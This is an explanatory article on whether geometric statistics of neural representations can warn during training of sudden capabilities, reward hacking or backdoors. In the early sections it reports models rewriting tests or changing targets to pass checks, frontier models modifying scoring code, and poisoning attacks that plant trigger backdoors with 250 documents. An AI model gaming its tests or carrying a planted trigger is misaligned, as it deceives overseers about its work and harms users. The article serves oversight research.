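# Can cheap statistics of representation geometry warn of trouble during AI training?

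## What is a geometry alarm supposed to detect, and how is it judged?

A neural network learns by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights, a little at each training step, so that its outputs score better on some measure. Engineers monitor training by plotting a few quantities, chiefly the loss (how badly the network predicts its training data) and, in some kinds of training, the reward. A geometry alarm also tracks a single number that summarises the shape of the network's internal activity, and it alerts them when that number changes in a suspicious way. The alert is meant to come before the network gains a new ability, learns to cheat on its training task, or picks up a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in its data.

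### From an input to a cloud of points

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so by the last layer the final token's vector carries information about the whole passage. The model predicts the next token from that vector. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector that the network produces for it at that layer.

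Researchers follow representations over time using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. They run a fixed set of inputs, the probe set, through every checkpoint and collect the vectors. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did this with passages of web text and two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. Each checkpoint yields a cloud of points, one per passage.

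Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates and formed a cigar-shaped cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The horizontal and vertical variances might both be 5, and the covariance 4. The covariance is positive because points farther to the right also tend to be higher up. The covariance matrix is a two-by-two table of these numbers. The variances alone don't show the cigar shape, since a round cloud could have the same ones. If we rotate the axes to line up with the cigar, the variance is 9 along its length and 1 across its width, and the covariance is zero. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and the spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The round cloud's spectrum is 5, 5, while a cloud with the same total variance squashed onto a line has the spectrum 10, 0.

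Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and as many eigenvalues. Effective rank, the most common statistic in this field, reduces those eigenvalues to roughly the number of directions in use. This summary omits a lot of information about the representations. For example, rotating the whole cloud leaves the spectrum unchanged. An engineer who sees effective rank fall knows that the representations have become concentrated along fewer directions, but not what the network has learned. Billa (2026) acknowledges in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* that such measures can detect that some reorganisation is happening inside a network, but not which mechanism the network is building.

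### The stages of training

Modern language models go through several kinds of training in sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one family of models from start to finish, with checkpoints released from every stage. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest. The model predicts the next token across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then continues on smaller amounts of selected material and long documents. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers to prompts. Olmo 3 then goes through preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the model with 32 billion weights, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and the later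 stages took about nine.

The events an alarm might target occur at different stages of this sequence. New abilities arise mostly in pretraining. Reward hacking requires a reward to exploit, so it occurs mainly in reinforcement learning. Outsiders can introduce a backdoor at any stage where they can influence the data.

### The three events

**A capability that appears abruptly.** One well-studied example is copying, in which a model learns to use the first occurrence of a repeated passage to predict the second. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured this in the Pythia models with repeated random sequences. After 1.07 billion training tokens, the models gained almost nothing from the repetition, 0.022 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability). At the next stage examined, around 2.1 billion tokens, they gained 9.7 nats, a factor of about 16,000 in probability.

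The date of such an event, and therefore the warning time before it, depends on how the event is measured. When Billa trained small networks on tasks like sorting and multiplication, the log-probability of the right answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. At that point, the networks typically got 0 to 15% of answers right. Billa chose to date a capability to the first step at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. Howe first used half of each run's own maximum as the threshold, but switched to a fixed one after finding that a single outlier late in training could distort it.

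**Reward hacking.** In the small environment built for *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks its solution in another. The puzzle is to combine some given numbers to reach a target. The model earns its reward if the test passes, so it can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it knows how to reach. One model ended up rewriting the test in 96% of its attempts, and another changed the target in about 60%. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that leading models also raised their scores on software tasks by modifying tests or scoring code. Hacking usually starts rare and spreads, so its onset also needs a convention. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first training step at which at least half of the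 sampled attempts are hacks.

**Backdoor insertion.** Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added altered documents to pretraining data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents, models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the older version of the attack, which targets image classifiers. The attacker stamps a small patch on a few training pictures and changes their labels. The classifier then assigns the attacker's label to any picture with the patch, while its accuracy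 on clean pictures hardly changes.

The start of a backdoor can be dated to the training step where the first poisoned example arrives or to the step where the trigger begins to work. Souly and colleagues found that the trigger works only once the model has seen enough poisoned examples. An alarm between those two steps comes too late to keep the first poisoned examples out, but early enough to stop the run before the trigger works.

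### Why the usual curves can miss them

The loss is an average over many predictions, so it can hide sudden changes in some of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in a model with 1.5 billion weights. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. Different tokens dropped at different times, so the average fell smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split changes in the loss by direction of weight change. They also found breakthroughs that the total loss hid, in which groups of related examples improved together.

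A backdoor is even harder to detect from the loss. The 250 poisoned documents amount to about 420,000 tokens, fewer than two in every million that the largest model saw, so any change in the loss on them will be invisible in the average. Ordinary evaluations don't help much either, because the model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger.

The reward curve has a different defect, because hacking pushes it up. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that developers cannot score what they actually want, so they train on a proxy, which diverges from the goal under strong optimisation. In Countdown-Code, the proxy (whether the test passes) climbed while the true reward (whether the arithmetic is right) collapsed. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same divergence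 where a language model grades answers against a list of criteria. Khalifa and colleagues could plot the true reward only because arithmetic is easy to check. In most real training nobody has that curve, so a run that is going wrong looks successful.

A direct test would catch any of these events if someone knew which ability, loophole or trigger phrase to test for. Geometry is appealing because effective rank needs no answer key or list of suspected problems, and it is quick enough to compute at every checkpoint (about one second each on Billa's smallest network, which is tiny). It also carries information that the loss lacks. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, Li and colleagues saw effective rank collapse, expand and contract again while the loss fell steadily.

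Even a statistic that needs no labels depends on assumptions, because somebody has to choose the probe set. Billa computed effective rank separately for each task, using 200 examples of the task whose emergence it was meant to signal. That needs no labels, but someone must know in advance which task to monitor. Detecting unforeseen abilities is harder because the alarm would have to work on general text. Detecting backdoors is also harder because the alarm would usually have to work on inputs that lack the trigger.

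### How to score an alarm

An alarm is a statistic plus a rule, such as "go off if effective rank falls by a third". To score it, researchers need some training runs in which the event happens and some, called negative runs, in which it never does. Sensitivity is the share of runs with the event in which the alarm goes off beforehand. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs in which it goes off. Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the event.

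Loosening an alarm's threshold catches more real events but also raises more false alarms, so neither the sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, examined warning statistics for sudden shifts in ecosystems. In one simulation, a threshold that caught 90% of the shifts gave a false-alarm fraction of about one half.

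Lead time has to be measured separately, because an alarm can track an event closely without giving advance notice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for fine-tuning runs in which a model turns broadly harmful. Among the 24 runs where both the alarm and the danger point occurred, the alarm came first in 4, at the same step in 16 and afterwards in 4, for a median lead of zero. The monitor is therefore useful for detecting the danger point, but it doesn't forecast it. In Howe's results for 30 small language models, two signals ranked the models equally well by when copying would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977 for each) but differed in lead time. A measurement of a particular internal circuit gave a median of 975 steps' notice, while a threshold on the loss gave 50.

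The number of false positives also depends on whether an alarm is scored by checkpoint or by run. The trait-space monitor produced five false positives when scored by checkpoint, but all five came from runs that later became dangerous, so they count as early warnings when scored by run.

Negative runs, in which the event never happens, are scarce. Some occur naturally. When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight off-the-shelf models, six never learned to hack. Others have to be created deliberately. Howe trained some models on a language without repetition, which gave them nothing to learn copying from, and others with a single layer, which cannot form the circuit that copying requires. Howe also warns about runs that seem negative only because they stopped too early. An alarm on such a run may be correct, since the event might have happened with more training.

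One run of each kind would not be enough, because timing varies by chance. Deng and colleagues ran each reinforcement-learning recipe ten times, changing only the random seed. They used five of the runs to predict the median onset of hacking in the other five, and the prediction was off by 24% on average.

### Four different claims

Papers on this subject tend to say that geometry "signals" or "anticipates" an event. Those words can refer to four different claims, each needing stronger evidence than the last.

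The weakest is that the statistic changes *during* the event. Li and colleagues, for example, found that representations expand in pretraining at the same time as the memorisation of short phrases peaks. An observation like this may help explain training, but it leaves no time to act.

A stronger claim is that the statistic changes *before* the event. Billa reports that whenever a network learned a hard task, at any of the six network sizes, effective rank had already collapsed and begun to recover. But effective rank collapsed for all eight tasks in the same early window, roughly steps 200 to 1,000, while the smallest network took about 5,700 to 6,900 steps to learn intermediate versions of the hard tasks. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in every run would have done as well. The smallest network also never learned the hardest form of multiplication, although its representations for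 multiplication collapsed like the rest. Billa's count for that network excludes this case because there was no event for the collapse to precede.

A monitor needs a statistic that changes *only* before the event, and a collection of runs in which the warning came before the event cannot establish that. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how such a collection can mislead. They simulated an animal population under constant conditions, with nothing driving it towards collapse, and selected the 266 runs in which it died out by chance. Before those collapses, the standard warning statistics rose more often than they did in the simulations as a whole. A population that drifts to extinction by chance has to take several steps in the same direction, and in hindsight those steps look like a trend. They recommend replicated experiments that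 keep every run, including those without a collapse. This is easier in machine learning than in ecology, because one can train a small network a hundred times but cannot rerun a natural ecosystem such as a lake.

The most demanding claim is that a rule fixed in advance works on new runs. Researchers who try many statistics, layers and thresholds on the same runs will find something that fits them. Howe guarded against this by publishing the circuit-based rule, with its threshold and its predicted window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before training ten models of a new width. Copying appeared inside the window in all ten, and none of three negative runs set off the alarm. But that rule relied on a circuit already known to come before copying. Howe also tested a label-free spectral statistic, related to effective rank, in the same way on small networks that generalise long after fitting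 their training data. In validation, its alarm had come 34,200 steps before generalisation. On new runs, the alarm went off when no generalisation followed, and most of what the statistic had detected turned out to be Howe's own experimental interventions.

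## What do the statistics measure, and what do they cost?

Researchers can reduce a set of representations to one number in several ways, and the results for the same set can differ by a factor of a hundred. Most methods start from the spectrum, while others use the distances between neighbouring representations or sort the representations into groups. An alarm threshold that suits one of these numbers is useless for another, so readers need to know which one a study used and how.

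### Numbers from the spectrum

Suppose a cloud varies along four directions, with variances 8, 4, 2 and 2. The simplest summary is the number of directions, 4. But a count gives a direction with a variance of 0.0001 the same weight as one with a variance of 8, and *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) points out that rounding errors alone can change it dramatically. The usual statistics therefore account for each direction's share of the variance. Here the total is 16, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

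Effective rank is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each direction's share of the variance. The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is zero when one direction has all the variance and largest when the variance is spread equally. In this example the entropy is 1.21, and its exponential gives an effective rank of 3.36 directions, compared with exactly 4 if the four variances were equal.

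The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, here 256/88, or 2.91. Squaring gives the large eigenvalues more influence. Stable rank gives the largest eigenvalue even more influence, because it is the total variance divided by that eigenvalue, here 16/8, or 2. On any spectrum, stable rank is the smallest of the three statistics and effective rank the largest, except when they tie. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) computed all three in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, using a fixed set of internal states from a model that operates web pages.

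*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines spectral entropy as the entropy of the shares divided by its maximum possible value, the logarithm of the number of coordinates. For the example, it is 1.21/1.39, or 0.875. Spectral entropy carries the same information as effective rank for a given network, but not across networks of different widths. A spectral entropy of 0.6 means about 18 effective directions in a layer with 128 coordinates and about 147 in a layer with 4,096.

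The spectral decay exponent, alpha, describes how fast the eigenvalues fall from largest to smallest. If the eigenvalue in position i is proportional to i^(−alpha), a plot of log eigenvalue against log position is a straight line with slope −alpha. A larger alpha means the leading directions hold more of the variance. Li and colleagues track alpha alongside effective rank because it doesn't depend on the width of the layer. The estimate varies with which eigenvalues are used in the fit, because the plot for a real spectrum is never exactly straight. In the example, a line fitted to all four points gives an alpha of 1.08, and dropping the last point raises it to 1.23.

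The table also shows the formulas' results for a longer spectrum, with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. This is closer to a language model's spectrum, because Li and colleagues found that those roughly follow a power law.

| Statistic | Formula | Eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 2 | Eigenvalues 1, 1/2, … 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), p = λ/Σλ | 3.36 | 180 |
| Effective rank from singular values | the same, p = √λ/Σ√λ | 3.83 | 787 |
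| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 2.91 | 34 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / largest λ | 2 | 7.5 |
| Spectral entropy | (−Σ p ln p) / ln d | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Decay exponent (alpha) | slope of the log-log plot, sign reversed | 1.08 | 1 |

The spread in the last column comes from the long tail of weak directions. Each holds little variance, but there are hundreds of them, and together they increase entropy while hardly changing stable rank.

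### Two quantities called RankMe

The table's second row is there because of a confusion in the literature. Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe as a way to choose between image networks trained without labels. They put the vectors into a matrix, one row per image, and apply the entropy formula to the matrix's singular values. When the vectors average to zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots shrinks the relative gap between large and small values, so the shares are more equal and the effective rank is higher than with the eigenvalues themselves.

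The original RankMe computes the shares from singular values, and so does Billa's. Li and colleagues use the same name but compute the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Billa's effective rank for gradients, in the same paper, also uses eigenvalues. The two studies' RankMe values are therefore not comparable. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because the gap depends on the whole spectrum. It is 14% for the short example and more than fourfold for the long one.

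The two versions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network started with the long spectrum in the table and ended with 300 equal eigenvalues. The eigenvalue version would rise from 180 to 300, while the singular-value version would fall from 787 to 300. An alarm set to go off when "RankMe" falls by a third would go off only with the singular-value version. Both versions showed the same early collapse and recovery in the Pythia models, so the broad shape of a curve can be similar under either one, but a numerical threshold chosen for one version can't be used with the other.

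Garrido and colleagues say that either version of RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same training method, because rank is not the only thing that determines how well a network performs. In their experiments, a high rank was necessary for good performance but didn't guarantee it.

### What distorts a reading of the spectrum

*The position of the cloud.* A covariance matrix describes variation around the average, so the first step is to subtract the average vector from every point. Suppose the four-direction cloud sits 12 units from the origin, along a fifth coordinate on which its points don't vary. Without this step, the offset acts as an extra direction with an eigenvalue of 12², or 144, and the effective rank is 1.56 instead of 3.36. (With singular values it is 3.29 instead of 3.83, a much smaller error.) A cloud that drifted away from the origin during training would then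 look as if it were collapsing. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, lists among the properties of any sensible measure of dimension that it should be unaffected by such shifts. Li and colleagues and Truong and colleagues work with centred data, while Billa's description of the method includes no centring step.

Centring doesn't help if one direction varies far more than the rest. A fifth direction with a variance of 144 would produce the same reading of 1.56, even if the other four carried everything the network needed. Li and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice science questions after deleting parts of the representation. Pythia-1B normally got 83.8% right. It got 84.9% with its ten strongest directions removed and 22.5% with only those ten kept, which is about what guessing would give with four options.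 So on this test, the model didn't need the directions that most influence stable rank and the participation ratio. Li and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer statistics that use the full spectrum.

*Too few samples.* A matrix with 50 rows cannot have a rank above 50, however many directions the network uses. The distortion starts well before that limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked it out for the participation ratio, which one can write as a ratio of two averages over pairs of inputs. The bottom average measures how similar two inputs' vectors are. With P inputs, one pair in every P matches an input with itself, and a vector is always maximally similar to itself. These self-pairs inflate the bottom of the ratio, so the estimate comes out too low. When the researcher can see every coordinate,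 as is usual with an artificial network, the approximate result is

1/estimate = 1/true value + 1/P.

With 200 inputs, a true participation ratio of 50 is estimated as 40, and a true ratio of 200 as 100. Even if the probe set stays fixed across checkpoints, as it does in monitoring, a fourfold rise still looks like a rise of two and a half times. Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving the self-pairs out of the averages. They tested this on sentences in nine languages passed through Llama 3, an open language model whose layers have 4,096 coordinates. With a tenth of the 483 sentences per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low at every layer, though it kept the overall pattern from layer to layer.

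Sample sizes vary widely. Garrido and colleagues use 25,600 images. Li and colleagues use 15,000 passages and say that about 10,000 are necessary. Truong and colleagues require more inputs than the layer has coordinates. Billa uses only 200 examples per task, and for the Pythia models some tasks have just 16, 26 or 30 prompts. For general text on the largest Pythia model, Billa reports effective ranks of 520 and 484 from 200 sequences. Since 200 vectors can't have an effective rank above 200, Billa must have pooled several token positions from each sequence.

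Random noise spreads variance over every direction, which raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) had this problem when it represented each token by its average vector over many contexts. The averages kept some variation from the contexts, and this variation differed in size by a factor of 700 between training runs. Better models had more of it because their vectors respond more to context, so the error was largest where the comparison mattered. The paper solved this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the covariance between the halves. Accidental variation in one half is unrelated to that in the other, so it cancels out.

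*Layer and token position.* Billa computed RankMe at every layer of several small networks at the point in training where it was lowest. In an eight-layer network trained on modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after division), RankMe was 14.8 at the first layer and 2.3 at the last. Chun and colleagues found instead that dimensionality in the fully trained Llama 3 rises towards the middle layers and then falls. A monitor therefore has to track a single layer, and most studies choose the last.

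What a statistic measures depends on which tokens it is computed from. Li and colleagues use the final token of each passage, so their cloud has one point per passage and shows how the model distinguishes passages. *SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) computes stable rank on all the tokens of a single answer, so its cloud shows how much the vectors vary within that answer. The formula is the same, but we can't infer anything about one number from a fall in the other.

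### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small neighbourhood, and researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbours. It can be much lower than effective rank. Points on a circle vary equally along two directions, so their effective rank is 2, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone locates any of them. A curve that winds through a hundred directions could have an effective rank near 100 and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1.

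The most common method, TwoNN, comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). For each point it uses only the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional patch, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches out to the second. A ball's volume grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r of the centre is (r/r₂)^d. The ratio r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds x with probability x^(−d). The median ratio is 2 on a line but only 1.07 in ten dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. This law doesn't depend on the density of the points, provided the density is roughly constant between a point and its second neighbour, as *Curvature-Aware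 Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) notes in its proof.

Hadfield's version of the procedure estimates d by sorting the ratios, plotting −ln(1 − F) against the logarithm of each ratio, and taking the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. Here F is the fraction of ratios less than or equal to the given ratio. A simpler alternative is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. It equals the number of points divided by the sum of the logarithms of their ratios.

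Take five points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 12. The point at 0 has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 4, so its ratio is 4. The other ratios are 3, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.33. The natural logarithms of the five ratios add up to 4.09, so the estimated dimension is 5/4.09, or 1.22. The true dimension is 1. The estimate would be the same if the line ran diagonally through a thousand-dimensional space, because it depends only on the distances between points.

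*A Novel Approach for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2025) surveys other maximum-likelihood estimators, which use more neighbours. A standard form takes the distances T₁ to Tₖ from a point to its k nearest neighbours, averages ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over the first k − 1 neighbours, and inverts the average. With k = 2, the average is just the logarithm of the TwoNN ratio, T₂/T₁. A larger k makes the estimate steadier, but the neighbours then cover a larger patch, over which the density may change and the surface may curve.

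These formulas can estimate one dimension for the whole cloud or a separate one for each point. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) computes a value at each point from the distances to its kth and 2kth neighbours, and recommends summarising these values by their median. With k = 1, each value is ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the TwoNN ratio. For the five points above, the median is 0.76, whereas maximum likelihood gave 1.22, so five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. *Less is More* (2025) applies TwoNN inside the neighbourhood of each token and averages the results. One of its experiments used 60,000 token vectors from 7,000 pieces of text, with neighbourhoods of 128. The local dimensions varied widely from token to token, which is a reason to distrust a single figure for the whole cloud.

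### What distorts an estimate of intrinsic dimension

The estimated dimension of data depends on the scale of measurement, just as a garden hose looks like a line from across the street and a curved surface from close up. Random noise fills every dimension at small distances, which is where TwoNN measures. Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on noisy artificial data of known dimension and found that its estimates were much too high. Hadfield reports that its estimates on artificial data are too low, and that this seems to be well known. Both can be right, because noise adds dimensions at short range, while in high-dimensional data without noise even the nearest neighbours are far apart, so TwoNN's assumption of even spacing fails. The original TwoNN paper handles noise by repeating the estimate at different scales. A monitor that uses one fixed scale can't distinguish a change in the network's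 noise from a change in its structure.

The method also fails on symmetric data. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, studied networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In the exact solution to this task, the numbers sit at positions that a set of rotations carries into one another. Every point therefore has the same pattern of distances around it and the same ratio r₂/r₁, but the method needs this ratio to vary between points. Here the two distances are equal, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Adding a little noise makes an estimate possible, but Kam and colleagues found that the estimate grew steadily as they reduced the noise over a thirtyfold range. On a continuous doughnut-shaped surface, the same procedure gave a stable estimate near the true dimension of 2.

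The trained networks behaved similarly. In a network that had solved the task perfectly, TwoNN gave an estimate of 68 dimensions for vectors with only 64 coordinates. Modular addition is the standard task in research on grokking, so the estimator is least reliable on some of the networks researchers most often apply it to. The failure more directly affects studies that measure the vectors of the numbers themselves than studies that pool tokens from many different sums, because the pooled vectors need not have this symmetry.

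### Clusters

A third family of statistics measures whether the cloud falls into separate groups. That could happen if, for example, a network handled inputs with a backdoor trigger differently from the rest. The best-known method for finding groups, k-means, starts from k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Cluster entropy is −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of points in each cluster. Two equal clusters give 0.69, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33.

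K-means returns as many clusters as the user chooses, so with k = 2 it returns two even if the data contain none. It splits a round cloud of points roughly in half, which gives a cluster entropy near the maximum. High cluster entropy is therefore not evidence of two groups, and a change in it could reflect only a shift in where k-means divides the points.

Separation indices are supposed to catch this. A point's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and high values indicate tight, well-separated groups. But data with no groups can still score well above zero. If points lie evenly along a line segment and k-means cuts the segment in the middle, the average silhouette is 0.63. A score therefore has to be compared with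 the score for a similar cloud that is known to have no groups.

Density-based clustering does not require the number of clusters in advance. It joins points that have enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as noise, so it can return one cluster or none. The user must instead choose the distance that counts as close. If the cloud of points expands during training, a fixed distance will split one group into several even though its shape has not changed.

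### Weights, gradients and the loss surface

All the statistics so far describe activations, which depend on the inputs as well as the network. One can also compute a spectrum directly from a layer's weight matrix, without a probe set. Truong and colleagues warn that earlier work on grokking uses the name "spectral entropy" for a statistic of the weights. A network can rearrange its representations without a matching change in its weight spectra, so the two quantities aren't interchangeable.

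The letter alpha is also used for two different quantities. One is the spectral decay exponent, the rate at which eigenvalues fall off with position. The other comes from a theory of weight matrices, summarised by Hadfield, in which alpha describes how many eigenvalues there are of each size. In this theory, a layer is best trained when alpha is 2, and lower values indicate overfitting. A software package called WeightWatcher computes this second alpha, which equals 1 + 1/a if the decay exponent is a. So when variance concentrates in fewer directions, the decay exponent rises and the WeightWatcher alpha falls.

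Some of Billa's comparisons use other kinds of quantities. Gradient effective rank applies the entropy formula to gradients, the weight changes that individual training examples would produce. It shows whether those changes point in similar directions. The local learning coefficient describes the loss surface around the current weights. Billa estimates it by taking 500 small, noisy training steps away from a checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises.

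### Costs

On Billa's smallest network, which has 405,000 weights, RankMe takes one second per checkpoint, the local learning coefficient takes 11 seconds, and gradient effective rank takes 85. The gap widens with size. Judging from Billa's log of computing time, gradient effective rank takes roughly 22 minutes per checkpoint on a network with 85 million weights. Computing RankMe on seven sets of prompts for three Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, took about six hours for 380 checkpoints on a single consumer graphics card, or just under a minute per checkpoint. Training small classifiers to read the answers out of the representations took far longer, at 146 hours for 1,130 checkpoints of networks with at most 85 million weights.

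For a large model, nearly all the computation for a spectral statistic goes into running the probe set through the network. Li and colleagues' 15,000 passages of up to 512 tokens contain at most 7.7 million tokens in total. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 10^17 arithmetic operations to process them, against about 10^12 for the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so one reading takes as much as training on 2.6 million tokens. The Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so a reading every thousand steps would add around 0.1% to the computation for training. Truong and colleagues report an overhead of less than 1% for spectral entropy on their much smaller networks. Stable rank takes even less computation because it needs only the total variance and the largest eigenvalue, and Tang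 and Yang call this computation negligible next to running the model.

Neighbour-based statistics scale less well because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of points. The 60,000 token vectors in *Less is More* form 1.8 billion pairs. A full dataset can contain millions of vectors, too many for an exhaustive search, so anyone tracking intrinsic dimension has to use a sample and keep the sample size and neighbourhood size the same at every checkpoint.

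## How do the statistics move when nothing is wrong?

Effective rank can collapse, triple and fall again while a model steadily improves. A monitor therefore has to compare each reading with what is normal for that stage of training and those training settings.

### The phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank and the spectral decay exponent, alpha, through the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. The geometry collapsed, then expanded, then contracted more slowly.

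The collapse happens while the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, is still rising to its full value. Li and colleagues call this short phase "warmup". Representations of different passages concentrate along a few dominant directions, and the model's output is correspondingly poor. After 1,000 steps, the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model wrote repetitive text that ignored its context.

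In the next phase, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking", effective rank grows two- to threefold and alpha falls, because variance spreads over more directions. The model is mostly learning short phrases. To measure this, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a lookup program that finds the longest match for the preceding words in the training data and predicts whatever usually came next. On a set of quiz questions, about 89% of the matches were five tokens long or shorter. Agreement between the Pythia models and the lookup program peaked late in this phase.

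Effective rank then falls and alpha rises, in the phase called "compression-seeking". Variance builds up along the leading directions, and agreement with the lookup program levels off or drops slightly, while the model keeps getting better. In each of six models, effective rank correlated negatively with accuracy on science questions across checkpoints (between −0.62 and −0.89), so more concentrated representations usually went with more right answers. This is weak evidence that concentration causes accuracy, because any quantity that drifts downwards during a run will correlate negatively with a skill that improves during it. The correlations also don't show whether a phase comes before any particular skill.

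The same pattern appeared in the intermediate layers, on other collections of text, and with different numbers and lengths of passages. The number of phases is less consistent. The 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model expanded and contracted again late in pretraining, so a second expansion alone is not a sign of trouble.

### Why the phases might occur

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model simple enough to analyse. It multiplies its input by one matrix to get a representation, then multiplies the representation by a second matrix to get a score for each class. The classes stand in for the tokens of a vocabulary. They trained it with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class.

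The model goes through all the phases only if some classes are more common than others and the representation has fewer coordinates than there are classes. Language models meet both conditions. A few tokens make up much of any text, and the representation has only a few thousand coordinates for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more.

Common classes dominate the early training steps, so the model separates those first. As its confidence on them rises, the representations spread out and effective rank rises. Rare classes separate last. By then the model has no spare coordinates, so it reuses directions it already has, and the strongest direction gains the most. In the simulation, the gap between the two largest singular values widened after about 200 steps, and effective rank fell.

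In this analysis, the singular value σᵢ of direction i changes at a rate proportional to gᵢσᵢ, where gᵢ measures how well that direction lines up with the model's current errors. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage and effective rank would stay constant. Effective rank therefore contracts only if the directions with the largest singular values also line up better than the others with the remaining errors.

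Li and colleagues also removed the conditions one at a time. With equally common classes, effective rank kept growing after warmup and never contracted. The same happened with four classes and three coordinates, which are enough to place four points at equal distances from one another, at the corners of a tetrahedron. When they replaced cross-entropy with squared error, the expansion soon levelled off.

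These experiments show that uneven frequencies and a narrow representation are enough to produce the phases in a simple model. They don't prove that the same mechanism operates in a real language model, which is nonlinear and in which learning from one passage changes the predictions for others. The analysis assumes that passages don't affect each other in this way. Still, the experiments give a reason not to expect the same phases in a network with a different loss or more balanced data.

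### A collapse that accompanies success

A classifier's effective rank can fall far in a successful run. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described *neural collapse*, a pattern in the last layer of well-trained classifiers. The representations of all examples in a class converge on the class average, and the averages end up equally long and as far apart as possible (summarised in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, 2025).

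The number of classes determines the effective rank of such a cloud. With ten equally common classes, nine eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, so the effective rank is 9 however wide the layer is. If the layer's effective rank was 100 early in training, learning the task perfectly would reduce it by 91%.

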